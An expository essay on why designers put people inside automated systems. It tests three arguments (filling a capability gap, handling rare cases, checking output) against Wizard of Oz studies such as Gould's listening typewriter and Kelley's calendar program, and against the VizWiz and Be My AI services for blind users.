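# Why put people inside automated AI systems? Three arguments and the cases that test them

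## The three arguments and what would count as evidence for them

Some systems that look automatic to their users have people working inside them. A person may type the answer that a phone then reads aloud, or decide a case that the software has set aside. A step that a person carries out while the system runs is a human-powered component. It differs from human work done beforehand, such as labelling the examples a program learns from, because somebody has to be available when a request arrives. Designers give three arguments for using people this way: a person can supply an ability the machine lacks, take the rare cases it handles badly, or check its output for mistakes.

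All three arguments can apply to one small request. A blind person photographs some cans with a phone, asks which one is the corn, and gets the reply "The right side". Bigham, Jayant and colleagues used this example in *VizWiz* (2010) to illustrate their phone application of the same name. Software of the time could turn printed text into speech, but it often failed on graphic product labels. It also needed the text centred in the picture, which is hard for a blind person to do, and then read out everything it found.

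A person could look at the photograph, listen to the question and answer it, as in VizWiz. Alternatively, the text-reading software could process the photograph first and pass it to a person only when it could not read the labels. Engineers call this handover a deferral, and it often depends on a confidence score, a number the system assigns to its own answer. Or the software could answer every time, with a person checking each answer against the photograph before the phone read it aloud.

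Deferral saves the most labour, but only if the software detects its own failures. A label misread as "corn" with a high confidence score would go straight to the user. Checking would in principle catch that mistake, but for a question this small it takes about as long as answering, because the checker has to look at the same cans.

### Crowd work and Mechanical Turk

VizWiz found its helpers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Amazon (2005) introduced the service as a reversal of the usual relation between people and computers, since a program could now give a person a task and receive the result. The company called this "Artificial Artificial Intelligence". According to the practitioners' magazine ACM Queue, a program sends the marketplace a task with a payment offer. A worker accepts the task and submits a result, the marketplace notifies the program,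 and the worker is paid once the customer approves the work. A crowd-powered system is one that sends its human steps to people recruited online in this way.

A program can call on a worker much as it calls other software, except for the latency, the time between the request and the response. Part of that time is spent finding a worker, so a system that needs quick answers can pay a group of people, called a standby pool, to wait for requests.

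*Mechanical Turk is Closing* (Kauffman, 2026) describes the marketplace from a worker's point of view. Kauffman took up the work in 2015, after an illness made it necessary to work from home, and relied on it as a full-time job. More than 500,000 workers had at one time signed up. A handful of institutions followed fair-pay guidelines, but pay was typically low, and Kauffman rejects the idea that workers in that position had freely chosen it. This matters for any claim that crowd-powered help is cheap, because a price of a few cents per answer is what the customer paid, which may be well below what the work was worth or what another labour market would charge.

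According to Amazon's *Closure FAQs* (2026), the marketplace closed permanently on September 30, 2026, and its workers are no longer available for the human review steps that customers could build with Augmented AI, another Amazon service. The prices and waiting times of VizWiz, and of the later conversational systems Chorus and Evorus, therefore come from a source of labour that is no longer available.

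### The 2022 statement

*Too Slow to Be Useful?* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) lists all three arguments in a short passage under the heading "Reasons for Having Humans in the Loop", and describes them as common arguments for human-powered components. The paper is about ECHOPAL, an experiment that put a person behind a smart speaker.

According to the **social-technical gap argument**, people's abilities can narrow the gap between what users want computers to do and what computers can do in practice. For example, users want to speak naturally, but the machine accepts only a limited set of commands. Putting a person inside the system can also serve research. It resembles a Wizard of Oz study, in which a hidden person does the work of a machine that does not yet exist, so researchers can learn how people would use it before anyone can build it.

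According to the **long tail argument**, a few kinds of request come up constantly, while many others are each rare but together make up a large share of the total. Computers can handle the frequent kinds and pass the unusual ones to people. In support, Huang and colleagues cite a 2017 paper on Revolt, a system in which crowd workers label data.

The **reality check argument**, the shortest of the three, is that many real settings need human oversight because existing technology is imperfect. The passage cites no source for it.

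The paper covers all this in a single paragraph, which summarises older ideas without testing them. The smart speaker experiment could not have tested them all, because it did not compare rare requests with common ones, or machine answers that a person had reviewed with unreviewed ones. The paper says only that its results "echoed some of these arguments", without specifying which.

The paper adds the proviso that many existing infrastructures were not made to work with human-powered components, which makes it "expensive or extra hard to honor the promised benefits". For example, its introduction gives response times of roughly 0.8 to 3.1 seconds for commercial voice assistants, but averages of half a minute to two minutes for the crowd-powered systems it lists. The waiting, pay, engineering and platform limits that come with fitting people into a system built for software can together be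 called the infrastructure cost.

### What Ackerman meant by the gap

The first argument takes its name from the "social-technical gap", a term that Ackerman (2000) used more narrowly in *The Intellectual Challenge of CSCW*. The paper is about computer-supported cooperative work (CSCW), the study of software that groups of people use to work together. Researchers in that field had found that people deal with one another flexibly, in ways that depend on fine details of the setting, and that much of ordinary office work is handling exceptions. Software could not accommodate this. Ackerman defined the gap as the distance between the social needs that designers know their software should meet and those they have the technical means to meet.

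Ackerman's main example is the Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), a standard that the World Wide Web Consortium was developing so that people could control what websites learned about them. Under P3P, a site sends the browser a machine-readable statement of who runs the site and what it does with personal data. The browser compares this statement with preferences the user has set. If they match, the two sides have an agreement and the user continues without interruption. If not, the browser can warn the user or leave the site. The designers also wanted the browser to hand over personal data automatically after an agreement, but they left this out of the first version, partly because nobody was confident of doing it well.

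Preferences are hard to set. A user who wanted full control would have to make a separate decision for every possible recipient and every piece of information, and the list would be practically endless. Grouping recipients reduces the number of decisions, but a rule for a group can be wrong in individual cases. A professor might hide a home telephone number from students and show it to colleagues, but then a prized honours student needs it for a consultation. People make such exceptions daily with hardly a thought, and they move between roles without announcing the change.

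Ackerman used this case to identify three shortcomings of software. It lacks nuance because it does not have the context and history that people use to draw fine distinctions. It lacks social flexibility because it makes people switch explicitly between states that they normally slip into and out of. It tolerates too little ambiguity because it requires people to specify their role, which they are often unclear about. According to Ackerman, designers of group software understood the social requirements well by 2000 but still could not build systems that met them.

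In the meantime, designers could look for "first-order approximations", a term he took from fluid dynamics for workable solutions that solve part of a problem with known trade-offs. Email is one, since it meets some social requirements and doesn't address others. Adding a chat channel to a shared drawing program is another, because users can then agree on whose line stays on the page. For P3P he proposed "privacy critics", small programs that watch what the user is doing and warn of trouble, for instance when a site asks for a combination of details that would identify the person. The critics only advise the user, who makes the decisions and can switch any of them off.

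None of these approximations uses a hired person in place of the software. Where people make up for what the machine lacks, those people are the users, and with the privacy critics the machine checks the person. Hiring someone would not obviously have helped with P3P, because a stranger employed to decide who may see a telephone number would also see it.

*On Automating Conversations* (Huang, 2020), which the 2022 passage cites for its Wizard of Oz point, had already read the gap more loosely, as the one between what people want to accomplish and what technology can do. The 2022 paper follows that reading. One person talking to a speaker in a kitchen has a gap in this sense, with no group or organisation involved. This looser reading has some basis, since Ackerman counted the gap among the central problems of human–computer interaction in general and admitted that P3P's troubles were partly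 those of an individual facing an interface. Still, his evidence concerned the social requirements of group activity, so it does not prove that a person inside a question-answering system will help.

The gap has also narrowed more on one reading than on the other. Ackerman considered the objection that a new technique, such as machine learning done properly or a new architecture like the neural network, would soon close it. He could not rule this out, but he replied that researchers had been trying for at least 20 years, that nobody had yet shown neural networks could do it, and that it was sensible to treat the gap as lasting until someone proved otherwise. Large language models, which are neural networks, now hold open conversations, so the gap has largely closed in the 2022 paper's own example. The same is not true of group activity. *Speculating About Multi-user Conversational Interfaces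 and LLMs* (2024) presents language models as an opportunity to bridge Ackerman's gap by supporting discussion and decisions in groups, for example as a facilitator who looks for consensus. The same paper warns that the model could overrule people in the group, and that a manipulated or badly designed facilitator could cause chaos.

### What each argument has to show

Evidence for the social-technical gap argument would be a case in which people supplied something that the software of the day could not. A success from 2010 is evidence only about the software of 2010, and the case for keeping the person lapses once a program can do the same work. What people's involvement revealed stays useful for longer. Huang recommends beginning with a system run by people and automating it piece by piece, because users can use it from the first day and their real requests then guide the automation.

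The corn is a good example of such a discovery. In *VizWiz::LocateIt*, a companion paper, Bigham, Jayant and colleagues point out that a blind person with a label reader may ask what one can says, then the next, until the answer is "corn". The person is searching for a particular can, but the label reader only identifies them one at a time. A human helper lets users ask "which can is the corn?", and a designer can learn from that question what to build. To count as evidence for this argument, a human-powered component should reveal a need or a trade-off that a survey or an ordinary prototype would have missed.

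The long tail argument holds only if the system can identify the hard cases, people do better than the system on them, and enough people are free when those cases arrive. The shape of the distribution guarantees none of these conditions. Rare requests are not necessarily hard, since a program may handle a rare request easily and fail on a common one. If the confidence score stays high on wrong answers, those cases never reach a person and the failure goes unnoticed. A person may also be unable to answer a question that the software can't, such as one about a blurred photograph.

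Meeting the staffing condition can be expensive even when a service defers few requests, if the answers have to be quick. If a service receives 1,000 requests an hour and defers 5 per cent of them to a person, at three minutes each, that makes 150 minutes of work an hour, enough to keep two and a half people busy on average. But requests arrive unevenly. With three people on duty, some users will have to queue, while six people would be idle for more than half of their paid time.

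For the reality check argument, the test is whether reviewers remove more errors than they add. That machines make mistakes is true, but it is a fact about machines, and the conclusion also needs a fact about the people who check them. Say that software gives 1,000 answers, of which 20 are wrong. A reviewer who puts half of the wrong ones right removes 10 errors. If the same reviewer also overturns 1 per cent of the 980 right answers, about 10 new errors come in and the review has achieved nothing. In general, if a share *e* of the answers is wrong, and the reviewer corrects a share *c* of the wrong answers and spoils a share *s* of the right ones, review reduces the number of errors only when

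*c* × *e* > *s* × (1 − *e*).

As the software improves, *e* shrinks and the condition gets harder to meet. With 10 wrong answers in 1,000 instead of 20, the same reviewer would remove 5 errors and add about 10. A missed tumour is worse than a false alarm, so a reviewer who catches a few grave mistakes may still be worth having even if they introduce a larger number of trivial ones. To show this, somebody has to state how much each kind of error counts and compare the software with its reviewer to the same software without one. A list of mistakes that reviewers caught is not enough, because it leaves out the ones they introduced.

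Whichever argument a designer relies on, the gain also has to justify the waiting time, wages and engineering work that the infrastructure requires. These are rarely measured in the same unit as accuracy, and how much of them a gain in accuracy justifies depends on the use. Half a minute may be an acceptable wait for help finding the right can in a kitchen. In a spoken conversation, where the other party normally replies within a second or two, that wait may leave the user wondering whether the device has stopped working.

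## The listening typewriter: a hidden person plays the machine

Long before Mechanical Turk, researchers had people stand in for machines to find out whether the machines would be worth building. *Perspectives on Ozlab in the cloud* (Pettersson and Wik, 2014) traces the practice in computing to 1971, when a human operator did part of the work of a self-service airline ticket machine. In 1975 a researcher named Malhotra had people solve a management problem by typing questions in ordinary English to what seemed to be a computer. Malhotra wrote the answers, and few participants realised this until he told them.

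In 1983, Gould, Conti and Hovanyecz asked whether an imperfect listening typewriter would still be useful to someone writing letters. The machine would show an author's spoken words on a screen, but the speech recognition of the time was not good enough to build a reliable one.

A participant sat in front of a screen and dictated into a microphone. A typist in the next room listened and typed, and the text appeared on the participant's screen. To simulate a limited vocabulary, a computer checked each typed word against a fixed dictionary and replaced any it did not find with XXXX.

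The researchers tested dictionaries of 1,000 words, 5,000 words and unlimited size, and had participants either pause after every word or speak continuously. Pauses make recognition much easier because they mark where one word stops and the next begins. The researchers compared the listening typewriter with handwriting and ordinary dictation.

Some versions did at least as well as these older methods, even with first-time users. Gould and his colleagues concluded that people could probably compose letters this way "at least as efficiently as with traditional methods" (quoted in Murray, Arnott and colleagues, *Experiments with a Full-Speed Speech-Driven Word Processor*, 1990). They also thought that word-by-word speech with a large vocabulary might be enough for a useful product, so engineers might not have to wait for continuous speech recognition. In 1986 IBM presented a word-by-word recogniser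 with a 5,000-word vocabulary, which it soon enlarged to 20,000 words.

### A faster typist

A good typist manages 60 to 70 words a minute, while people talking freely reach 150 to 200. Newell, Arnott and Dye (1987), in *A Full Speed Speech Simulation of Speech Recognition Machines*, pointed out that a typist therefore forces the speaker to slow down, which may bias the results. At the University of Dundee, they replaced the typist with an operator using a shorthand keyboard, and a computer turned the shorthand into ordinary spelling almost at once. The operator could keep up with natural speech at about 95 per cent accuracy. Newell and colleagues acknowledged that no automatic recogniser they could foresee would be nearly as accurate, so they planned to have software add errors.

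When Murray and colleagues repeated part of Gould's experiment with this operator, people did not write any faster. In the first trial they produced 7.9 words of finished text a minute, fewer than Gould's participants, and only 38 per cent of the words they spoke ended up in the document. The researchers suspected the editing commands, which were as primitive as a dictation machine's. People seemed to be dictating a word or two at a time to avoid going back to make corrections. In a second trial, with 22 participants, the rate was 10.9 words a minute. That was about what Gould had measured for people new to dictation, but slower than the 17.9 words a minute the Dundee participants wrote by hand.

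More flexible commands did not help. Five retired executives, who could give editing orders in something close to ordinary English, averaged 4.6 words a minute. In the last experiment, most of the 11 participants dictated first and edited afterwards, spending about 5 minutes dictating and 17 minutes editing. They would have finished sooner with a simple keyboard editor. Murray and colleagues concluded that a typewriter operated by speech alone would probably be acceptable only where people could not use their hands.

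The two sets of results are hard to compare directly, because Gould tested office workers writing letters and the second Dundee trial used students summarising documents. But the Dundee result is more useful to a designer. If people write slowly with a recogniser better than any that engineers expect to build, a worse recogniser is unlikely to speed them up, at least with the same editor. A designer can learn less from a success with an over-capable stand-in, because the finished product may lack the ability that produced the success. The Dundee team set out to study editing as well as recognition, partly because the commands in Gould's experiment were primitive, and the last experiment confirmed their concern. Most participants spent over three times as long correcting text by voice as dictating it, so faster transcription alone would have saved them little time.

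### Kelley's calendar

Around 1980, John Kelley, then a doctoral student at Johns Hopkins University, named the method after the Wizard of Oz, who turns out in L. Frank Baum's novel to be a man working a device from behind a screen. Kelley's laboratory had an actual curtain. Kelley (2018) recalls in *Wizard of Oz (WoZ)* that OZ at first also stood for "Offline Zero", but people laughed at the acronym and he dropped it. John Gould of IBM was the main sponsor of the work.

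Kelley wanted to make the hidden person unnecessary. His program, CAL (Calendar Access Language), was designed to let people with little or no computer experience manage their appointments by typing ordinary English. *An Iterative Design Methodology for User-Friendly Natural Language Information Applications* (1984) describes six steps. Kelley began by interviewing 23 professionals about their calendars. Some refused even to think about when a future appointment would end, so he gave up the idea of requiring an ending time. Next he wrote the functions that store and change appointments. He then ran a first round of sessions in which the program could not interpret any English, and he interpreted every request from another room.

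In the fourth step, Kelley used the sentences people had typed in that round to build a first set of dictionaries and rules. In the fifth, the program tried to handle each request, and he intervened only when it went wrong. A second screen showed him the participant's keystrokes as they happened, so he had time to prepare. After each session, he added the words and phrasings that the program had failed to handle. He also re-ran difficult requests from earlier sessions to check that the changes had not broken anything.

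The first participant contributed 55 words to the dictionary. The second used 40 different words, 22 of them new. After ten sessions of about an hour the dictionary had nearly stopped growing, and by the end of the fifteenth Kelley hardly needed to intervene. His participants included a Jesuit priest, a symphony conductor and a flight instructor, so the convergence is unlikely to reflect one trade's jargon. Kelley suggested that people may use fewer uncommon words when they believe they are addressing a machine.

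In the sixth step, six new people used CAL with no hidden person operating it. They entered 87 appointments, and 3 ended up wrong in the calendar, a success rate of 97 per cent. All 3 came from one participant who typed times without a colon, as in "630". Counting 2 more errors that users noticed and corrected lowers the rate to 94 per cent. Adding the 2 entries that CAL gave up on lowers it to 92 per cent, and adding the 5 cases in which it had to ask what the user meant lowers it to 86 per cent.

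This is stronger evidence than a simulation alone, because Kelley removed the person and measured how the program performed without one. The evidence is also narrow, since six people used the program for about an hour each, and a dictionary built from talk about appointments is of little use for anything else. Kelley accepted that limit, but argued that a designer could repeat the procedure for another office task with similar effort. Decades later, Huang recommended much the same approach of starting with people and automating piece by piece.

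### How to be a convincing computer

People type slowly, misspell words and phrase the same answer differently each time, and any of these can give a wizard away. Dahlbäck, Jönsson and Ahrenberg, in *Wizard of Oz Studies* (1993), describe a workstation they built at Linköping University so that the wizard seldom had to compose anything. For one simulated system, a travel agency selling holidays in Greece, the menus held about 40 pages of prewritten text. The wizard could send general information about the island of Lefkada from its menu entry, or go one level deeper and send a description of a particular hotel.

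The timing of replies needed the same care. The wizard could send "Wait ..." with a single command to acknowledge the customer immediately while searching for an answer. Templates sped up database queries, and software wrote the confirmation when a customer ordered a trip. A log recorded each exchange and its time.

In spoken simulations, the wizard's voice is also a problem. The 1997 European EAGLES handbook on spoken language systems gives sample instructions in its section *Wizard of Oz (WOZ)*. The wizard types what the caller says and then reads aloud only what the computer displays, with as little intonation as possible, while equipment distorts the voice to sound synthetic. Because this is a lot for one person, some teams use two wizards, one to listen and speak and the other to work out the answers.

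Participants need a reason to use the system, but if the experimenter tells them exactly what to ask, they will repeat the experimenter's wording. Experimenters usually give them a scenario instead. For example, a participant has to meet an aunt who is flying in from Hong Kong that evening, and must decide what to ask and in what order.

Preparation can take longer than the study. For some applications, Dahlbäck and colleagues ran 20 to 40 pilot sessions before they were satisfied with the scenario and the wizard's performance. According to the handbook, a simulation is worth running only if it is cheaper than building the system.

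### Conditions for a valid simulation

Fraser and Gilbert (1991), in *Simulating speech systems*, reviewed the use of the method for speech systems and suggested a general procedure. The EAGLES handbook, which cites their review, sets three conditions in a section called *Design by simulation*. A person must be able to do the machine's job at a realistic pace, which rules out tasks such as heavy database work. The designers must be able to specify in detail how the future system will behave, or the wizard will not know what to imitate. The participants must keep believing they are dealing with a computer.

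Requiring a specification is awkward because designers often run the study to write one. The handbook recommends working in rounds. In the first round, the wizard understands requests as freely as any person would. The designers then use what participants said to set limits on the wizard for the next round. They repeat this until the simulation and the specification match.

A speech recogniser's errors are harder to imitate than its limits. A wizard holding a conversation cannot also mishear five words in every hundred at random. Software can corrupt the text at the right rate if the wizard types fast enough. Gould's dictionary worked on a similar principle, but it simulated only missing vocabulary, by showing XXXX in place of words it didn't contain. A real recogniser also replaces right words with wrong ones, and a reader will spot XXXX more easily than a plausible mistake.

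Dahlbäck and colleagues drew their own conditions from studies that had failed. The system behind the wizard should be either finished or wholly simulated. They abandoned a program that advised on property tax because no scenario could keep participants away from the gaps in its knowledge. The task should also have many acceptable outcomes, so that people explore, and the wizard should have prepared replies and guidelines drawn from pilot sessions.

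They did not, however, ask their wizards to imitate any particular limits. They argued that nobody could say what language software would eventually manage, and that people cannot consistently play a machine that misses some of what is said. Maulsby, Greenberg and Mander took the opposite view. In 1993 they simulated Turvy, a software assistant that users could teach to do repetitive tasks. According to Pettersson and Wik, the three insisted that Turvy's behaviour follow a formal model, because users might otherwise come to rely on abilities that no real system would have.

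Each position suits a different purpose. A designer who wants to know what people would ask of an unrestricted machine should let the wizard understand everything. VizWiz later used people in roughly this way to prototype a search tool. A designer who wants to predict how people will get on with a product due next year needs a wizard with the same faults as the product. Either experiment shows what people would do with the machine if it existed, but not whether anyone can build it.

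The people who play the machine, called wizards, get tired and may behave differently from one session to the next. Pettersson and Wik cite a 2010 study in which wizards with the same training and written protocols still developed different styles of dealing with participants. Using several wizards prevents one person's habits from affecting all the data, but it makes the study longer and the system less uniform.

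### Deceiving the participants

Hiding the wizard usually means misleading the participants, and Fraser and Gilbert objected to this on ethical grounds. Dahlbäck and colleagues at Linköping replied that some questions can't be studied any other way. People use pronouns and similar expressions differently when they think they are addressing a computer, and they have too little conscious control over this to reproduce it by pretending. The researchers interviewed every participant afterwards, explained what they had done and why, and offered to destroy the record. Nobody objected, and the researchers thought this might be because nobody had felt embarrassed.

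That defence is reasonable for a study about Greek holidays, but it is weaker when people reveal something private, because a stranger has already read it by the time of the debriefing. Kelley's participants typed in their real appointments, although he had found in his own interviews that some people guard their calendars closely. He told them that he would be in the next room watching the printout, but not that he might be writing the replies.

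Researchers can deceive people less. In a simulated flight information service, Fraser and Gilbert (1991, *Effects of system voice quality on user utterances in speech dialogue systems*) told callers nothing about what was answering them, and the callers concluded that it was a computer. The researchers avoided an outright lie but left the false belief in place. Turvy's users knew that a person was playing the part, but still spoke more curtly to Turvy than to the experimenter who was helping them.

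Disclosure can change the results, though. In the first Dundee trial, participants who knew about the shorthand operator rated the system more highly than those who thought they were talking to a machine. A team that wants ratings of a future product therefore has more reason to hide the operator than one that only wants ideas.

### Language models as wizards

Transcription, the job of Gould's typist, is now a standard online service. *SRWToolkit* (Nilgar, Van Laerhoven and Kinoti, 2025) describes software that sends a user's speech to Google for transcription and passes the text to a language model. The model answers as an on-screen robot, such as a hospital receptionist or a mathematics teacher. The paper calls this a Wizard of Oz toolkit, although no person writes the replies. It also cites work by Fang and colleagues (2024) on "LLM wizards", in which language models took over the wizard's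 role and greatly reduced the manual work.

Nilgar and colleagues had 11 students and colleagues design three such characters and talk to them, and the participants found the toolkit usable. The study didn't include a human wizard for comparison, so it doesn't show whether people would have behaved the same way with one. That may not matter if the finished product will run on the same model, because the prototype then has the product's real abilities and faults. But if the designers prototype with a strong model and ship a weaker one, they again have the old problem of a wizard that is cleverer than the product.

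Pang, Schroeder and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the LLM-ification of CHI*, reviewed 153 papers that involved language models, published from 2020 to 2024 at CHI, the leading conference on human–computer interaction. They found five roles for the models, including powering a working system, as in the robot toolkit, and standing in for the participants. Authors often worried about whether the results were valid and reproducible, yet most of them used closed models. The review categorized what the models did, so it does not show how many researchers still use a human wizard.

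At least one team found that it needed both a human wizard and a real model. *Prototyping Multimodal GenAI Real-Time Agents with Counterfactual Replays and Hybrid Wizard-of-Oz* (Gmeiner, Holstein and Martelaro, 2025) describes SocraBot, an assistant that follows an engineer's screen and spoken thoughts during a design task and offers questions and suggestions. An earlier study with a human wizard had shown which kinds of help were worth offering, such as questions that made designers reflect. But a person acting alone rarely reproduces the failures typical of a real model, so in the next stage OpenAI's GPT-4o drafted the messages and a team member decided during live sessions which to send.

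The sessions showed that the model often misinterpreted what the user was doing. Gmeiner and colleagues then separated the instructions for interpreting the user's activity from those for writing the message, and let the wizard override the model. The support became better targeted and the users' designs improved measurably. While Gould's typist had stood in for a missing machine, this wizard screened the output of an existing one, which is closer to the reality check argument. To learn how SocraBot would do without the wizard, the team would have to let it run alone, which was Kelley's last step.

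## VizWiz: strangers answer blind people's questions about photographs

Kelley and the other wizards answered in place of a machine in laboratory sessions, mostly to find out what to build. Blind users took the VizWiz phone application home and asked about their own ovens, cans and pillows, knowing that people were answering.

Bigham and colleagues first described the idea to 11 people and asked what they would use it for. The participants wanted to read road signs, café menus, clothing tags and the cooking instructions on packaged meals, and some wanted to know whether a shirt was stained. A popular text-reading program for phones cost about $1,000 and failed on many of these. When it failed, people asked a sighted friend, if one was around.

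### From the photograph to the spoken answer

To find out which can was the corn, a blind user opened VizWiz on an iPhone 3GS, and the phone's built-in screen reader spoke the instructions. The user double-tapped once to take the photograph, again to start recording the question and a third time to stop. The phone sent the picture and the recording to a server, where a speech recognition program tried to turn the question into text. Each worker saw a web page with the photograph, the text and a button to play the recording, and typed an answer. The phone read the answers aloud in the order they arrived.

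Finding a worker was the slow part, because a task on Mechanical Turk sits in a list until somebody picks it up. Bigham and colleagues wrote a program called quikTurkit that started recruiting workers before the user had sent a question. VizWiz alerted the server as soon as the user began taking a picture. Users took 61 seconds on average to take the picture and another 17 to record the question and send both, so quikTurkit had 78 seconds to recruit workers before the question arrived.

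It used the time to advertise tasks to workers. Workers accept only a fraction of posted tasks within the first few minutes, so quikTurkit posted up to 64 times as many as it needed. It released them in small batches, at most four every ten seconds, which kept some near the top when workers sorted the list by date. It also varied the title and the pay so the tasks appeared in more places in the search results.

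The server gave old questions to workers who arrived before a new one. Each task consisted of three questions, and after every answer the server assigned whichever question had the fewest answers so far, so a new question went to the next worker who became free. Answers went straight to the researchers' own server, so the user could hear the first one while the worker was still finishing the task.

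### Eleven users and 82 questions

Bigham and colleagues gave VizWiz to 11 blind iPhone users and asked them to use it at least once a day for a week. The users asked 82 questions. Of these, 22 were about colours, and 27 asked what something was or what kind of thing it was. Others asked workers to read text, to say whether an object was in the picture, or to identify a banknote.

Workers could answer only 55 of the 82 questions (67.1 per cent) from the photograph. For the rest, 17 photographs were too blurred and 9 too dark. Speech recognition worked for just 13 questions, but this mattered less because workers could play the recording.

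The first answer was correct in 71 cases, and every question had a correct answer by the third. However, Bigham and colleagues also counted an answer as correct if it accurately explained why the worker could not help, such as the picture being too blurred. That is a reasonable way to judge the workers, who can't read an illegible label, but it means that users could get the information they wanted from at most two questions in three.

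A correct answer among the first three is also less useful if the user cannot tell which one is correct. One participant asked what temperature the oven was set to. After 69 seconds a worker replied that it looked like 425 degrees but was hard to see, and the next two said 400 and 450. The disagreement at least showed the user that the picture was hard to read, which a single confident answer would not have done.

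On average, users waited 133.3 seconds for the first answer. Taking and sending the picture took another 78 seconds, so the whole process took about three and a half minutes from opening the camera. The average wait was 105.5 seconds when the photograph was usable and 170.2 seconds when it was not. In the seven cases where the photograph was usable and the speech recognition had also worked, the average was 67.1 seconds.

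The 36 seconds often quoted for VizWiz covers only the time a worker took to answer a question. Users also had to wait for a worker to be found. Even with a worker already at the site, Bigham and colleagues expected a new question to wait 18 seconds for that person to become free, which makes 54 seconds in all. Several workers shorten the wait because the quickest answers first. Among the regular workers, average answering times ranged from 7 to 94 seconds.

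Each question cost $0.07 and received an average of 3.3 answers. Half of the tasks offered paid one cent for three answers, a quarter paid two cents, and a quarter paid three cents. At 36 seconds an answer, a worker would have earned between 33 cents and a dollar an hour.

The seven-cent figure also seems to leave out most of the work. The 82 questions received about 270 answers, but workers gave 3,987 in total, presumably most of them to old questions that kept them busy until a new one came in. If workers completed all those tasks at the lowest rate of one cent, the bill would have been about $13, or 16 cents for each question a user asked.

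Ten of the users filled in a survey afterwards. They found VizWiz useful, wanted to keep using it and would have paid just over $5 a month on average. Several were frustrated that they could not talk to the person answering. One wanted to talk while handling the object, which a single photograph with a single question did not allow.

### The price of a shorter wait

The second version of VizWiz warned users when a picture seemed too dark or blurry. For one day, quikTurkit also kept about eight workers on standby, paying them to answer old questions until a user asked a new one. Three people from the first study asked 15 questions that day and waited an average of 27.0 seconds for a correct answer. The sample is tiny, and the new warnings may have helped a little, but the wait was much shorter, as one would expect when no workers had to be recruited.

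The pool cost $4.67 an hour, and Bigham and colleagues estimated that it could supply about 700 answers an hour. At full use, each answer would cost two thirds of a cent. But the pool had only three users, and running it for 24 hours at that rate would cost $112, or about $7.50 for each of the 15 questions, which is more than the users were willing to pay for a month.

The two prices differ because different numbers of users shared the same eight people. To match the first study's seven cents, the pool would have needed about 67 questions an hour, day and night. Bigham and colleagues acknowledged that the pool was expensive for one person and expected the cost to fall as more people joined.

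### LocateIt and the cereal shelf

The corn question was really a request for help finding something, and Bigham and colleagues built a second tool, LocateIt, to explore that need. Software could not yet pick out an arbitrary object in a photograph, so a person did that.

The user photographed a whole shelf and asked for one product, and a helper outlined it in the picture. The phone then used its compass and motion sensor to work out which way the user should turn, and guided them with clicks. Once the user was close, software compared the colours in front of the camera with those inside the outline, and the phone played a sound or spoke a number to show how well they matched.

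Seven people, four of them totally blind, used LocateIt to find cereal boxes among 15 on three shelves. They also searched with a talking barcode scanner, which named each box as they scanned it. The two methods took about the same time, 92.2 seconds with LocateIt and 85.7 with the scanner. They found the right box every time with the scanner. With LocateIt, they chose it on the first attempt in 12 of 21 searches and on the second in another 7.

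The comparison slightly favors LocateIt because the researchers drew the outlines themselves in about 10 seconds, whereas they expected workers on Mechanical Turk to need almost 30. With hired workers, LocateIt would have been slower than the scanner by nearly half a minute.

LocateIt was more successful as a prototype. The outline brought users to the right part of the shelf in 30.7 seconds on average, so most of the wrong choices probably came from the colour matching that followed. The researchers also learned that users had trouble walking straight towards a target between clicks, and that the totally blind participants could not judge how far from a box to hold the phone. An interview would probably not have revealed either problem. All the participants said they would use a barcode reader on their phone, though none wanted to carry a separate scanner. This suggested that a tool for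 packaged food might not need a human helper. LocateIt would have had an advantage with objects that have no barcode, but the study didn't include any.

### Four years of public use

The researchers released VizWiz to the public in May 2011. *VizWiz Grand Challenge* (Gurari, Li and colleagues, 2018) reports that 11,045 people used it to ask 72,205 questions over four years. The total later passed 100,000, according to *Is there anything else I can help you with?* (Huang, Lasecki and colleagues, 2016), which presents VizWiz as one of the few crowd-powered systems to have left the laboratory.

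Huang and colleagues explain that the public version of VizWiz gave up some speed and some duplicate answers to keep costs down, and relied more on users to judge whether an answer was plausible. Over the four years, questions came in at about two an hour. At that rate, the standby pool of 2010 would have cost more than $2 a question. The public version could also send questions to an image recognition service, or to the user's contacts through Facebook, Twitter or email.

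The questions were also valuable as a record of what blind people wanted to know and what their photographs looked like. About two thirds came from users who had agreed to share them anonymously. Gurari and colleagues turned these into a public dataset of more than 31,000 photographs with questions. They had workers transcribe the spoken questions so that nobody could recognise a voice. They also removed thousands of pictures that showed private details such as faces, addresses and bank cards, although strangers on Mechanical Turk had already seen such pictures while answering. The researchers then collected ten new answers to each remaining question.

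In 28.63 per cent of cases, at least half of the ten workers called the question unanswerable. That is close to the third of questions that had failed in the first week of VizWiz, so better phones and more practice had not solved the problem of taking a photograph without being able to see it.

Three leading programs for answering questions about images scored about 0.14 on the new photographs, while people scored 0.75 on the same measure. The programs had been trained on pictures taken by sighted people, with questions written to go with them. Most of the common answers in the VizWiz data were not among the answers they had been trained to give. After training on VizWiz photographs, the best of them scored 0.475.

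Much of that improvement came from recognising unanswerable questions. The best retrained program scored 0.776 on these, compared with 0.294 on the largest group of answerable ones. When each group is weighted by its size, more than half of the program's total score came from correctly saying that a question had no answer.

A program that can do this is useful because it can immediately ask for another picture. To support the long tail argument, it would also have to identify the questions that it cannot answer but a person could.

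From the beginning, Bigham and colleagues had hoped to have people back up automatic methods that were fast and cheap but fragile. One plan was to run text-reading software on every photograph and ask a person only if the software found no text. Under this rule, no person would check a misread label, because the software would still have found text.

### Volunteers and an AI describer

Be My Eyes addressed both the cost and the lack of conversation by connecting blind users with sighted volunteers over live video. A volunteer can ask the user to turn the can round or hold the phone further back. Huang and colleagues pointed out that one-to-one calls depend on reliable helpers being available, and thought relying on volunteers would be impractical in more general settings. Commercial services such as Aira employ trained interpreters for the same work.

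Be My Eyes later added an AI tool that describes photographs. According to *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance* (2025), the company built it on OpenAI's GPT-4 and called it first Virtual Volunteer, then Be My AI. The user takes a photograph, hears a description straight away, and can then ask questions about it or send more pictures.

People ask different questions when an AI has already described the photograph. For *Say It My Way* (2026), Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues collected 363 interactions from 11 blind people who used Be My AI for ten days. Only 8.79 per cent included a question about what an object was, compared with 44 per cent in a sample of VizWiz questions, probably because users already knew from the description. They also asked a new kind of question, about where things were. When the first photograph did not show what they needed, they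 could immediately take more, which solved the problem in about two thirds of cases.

Participants said most of these interactions succeeded, but they could report only the failures they noticed. One asked for the expiry date on a bag of salad, heard "February 2024" and knew it couldn't be that old. Others accepted wrong answers about the controls of a microwave or a washing machine, and had no easy way to check those answers.

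### How often the descriptions are wrong

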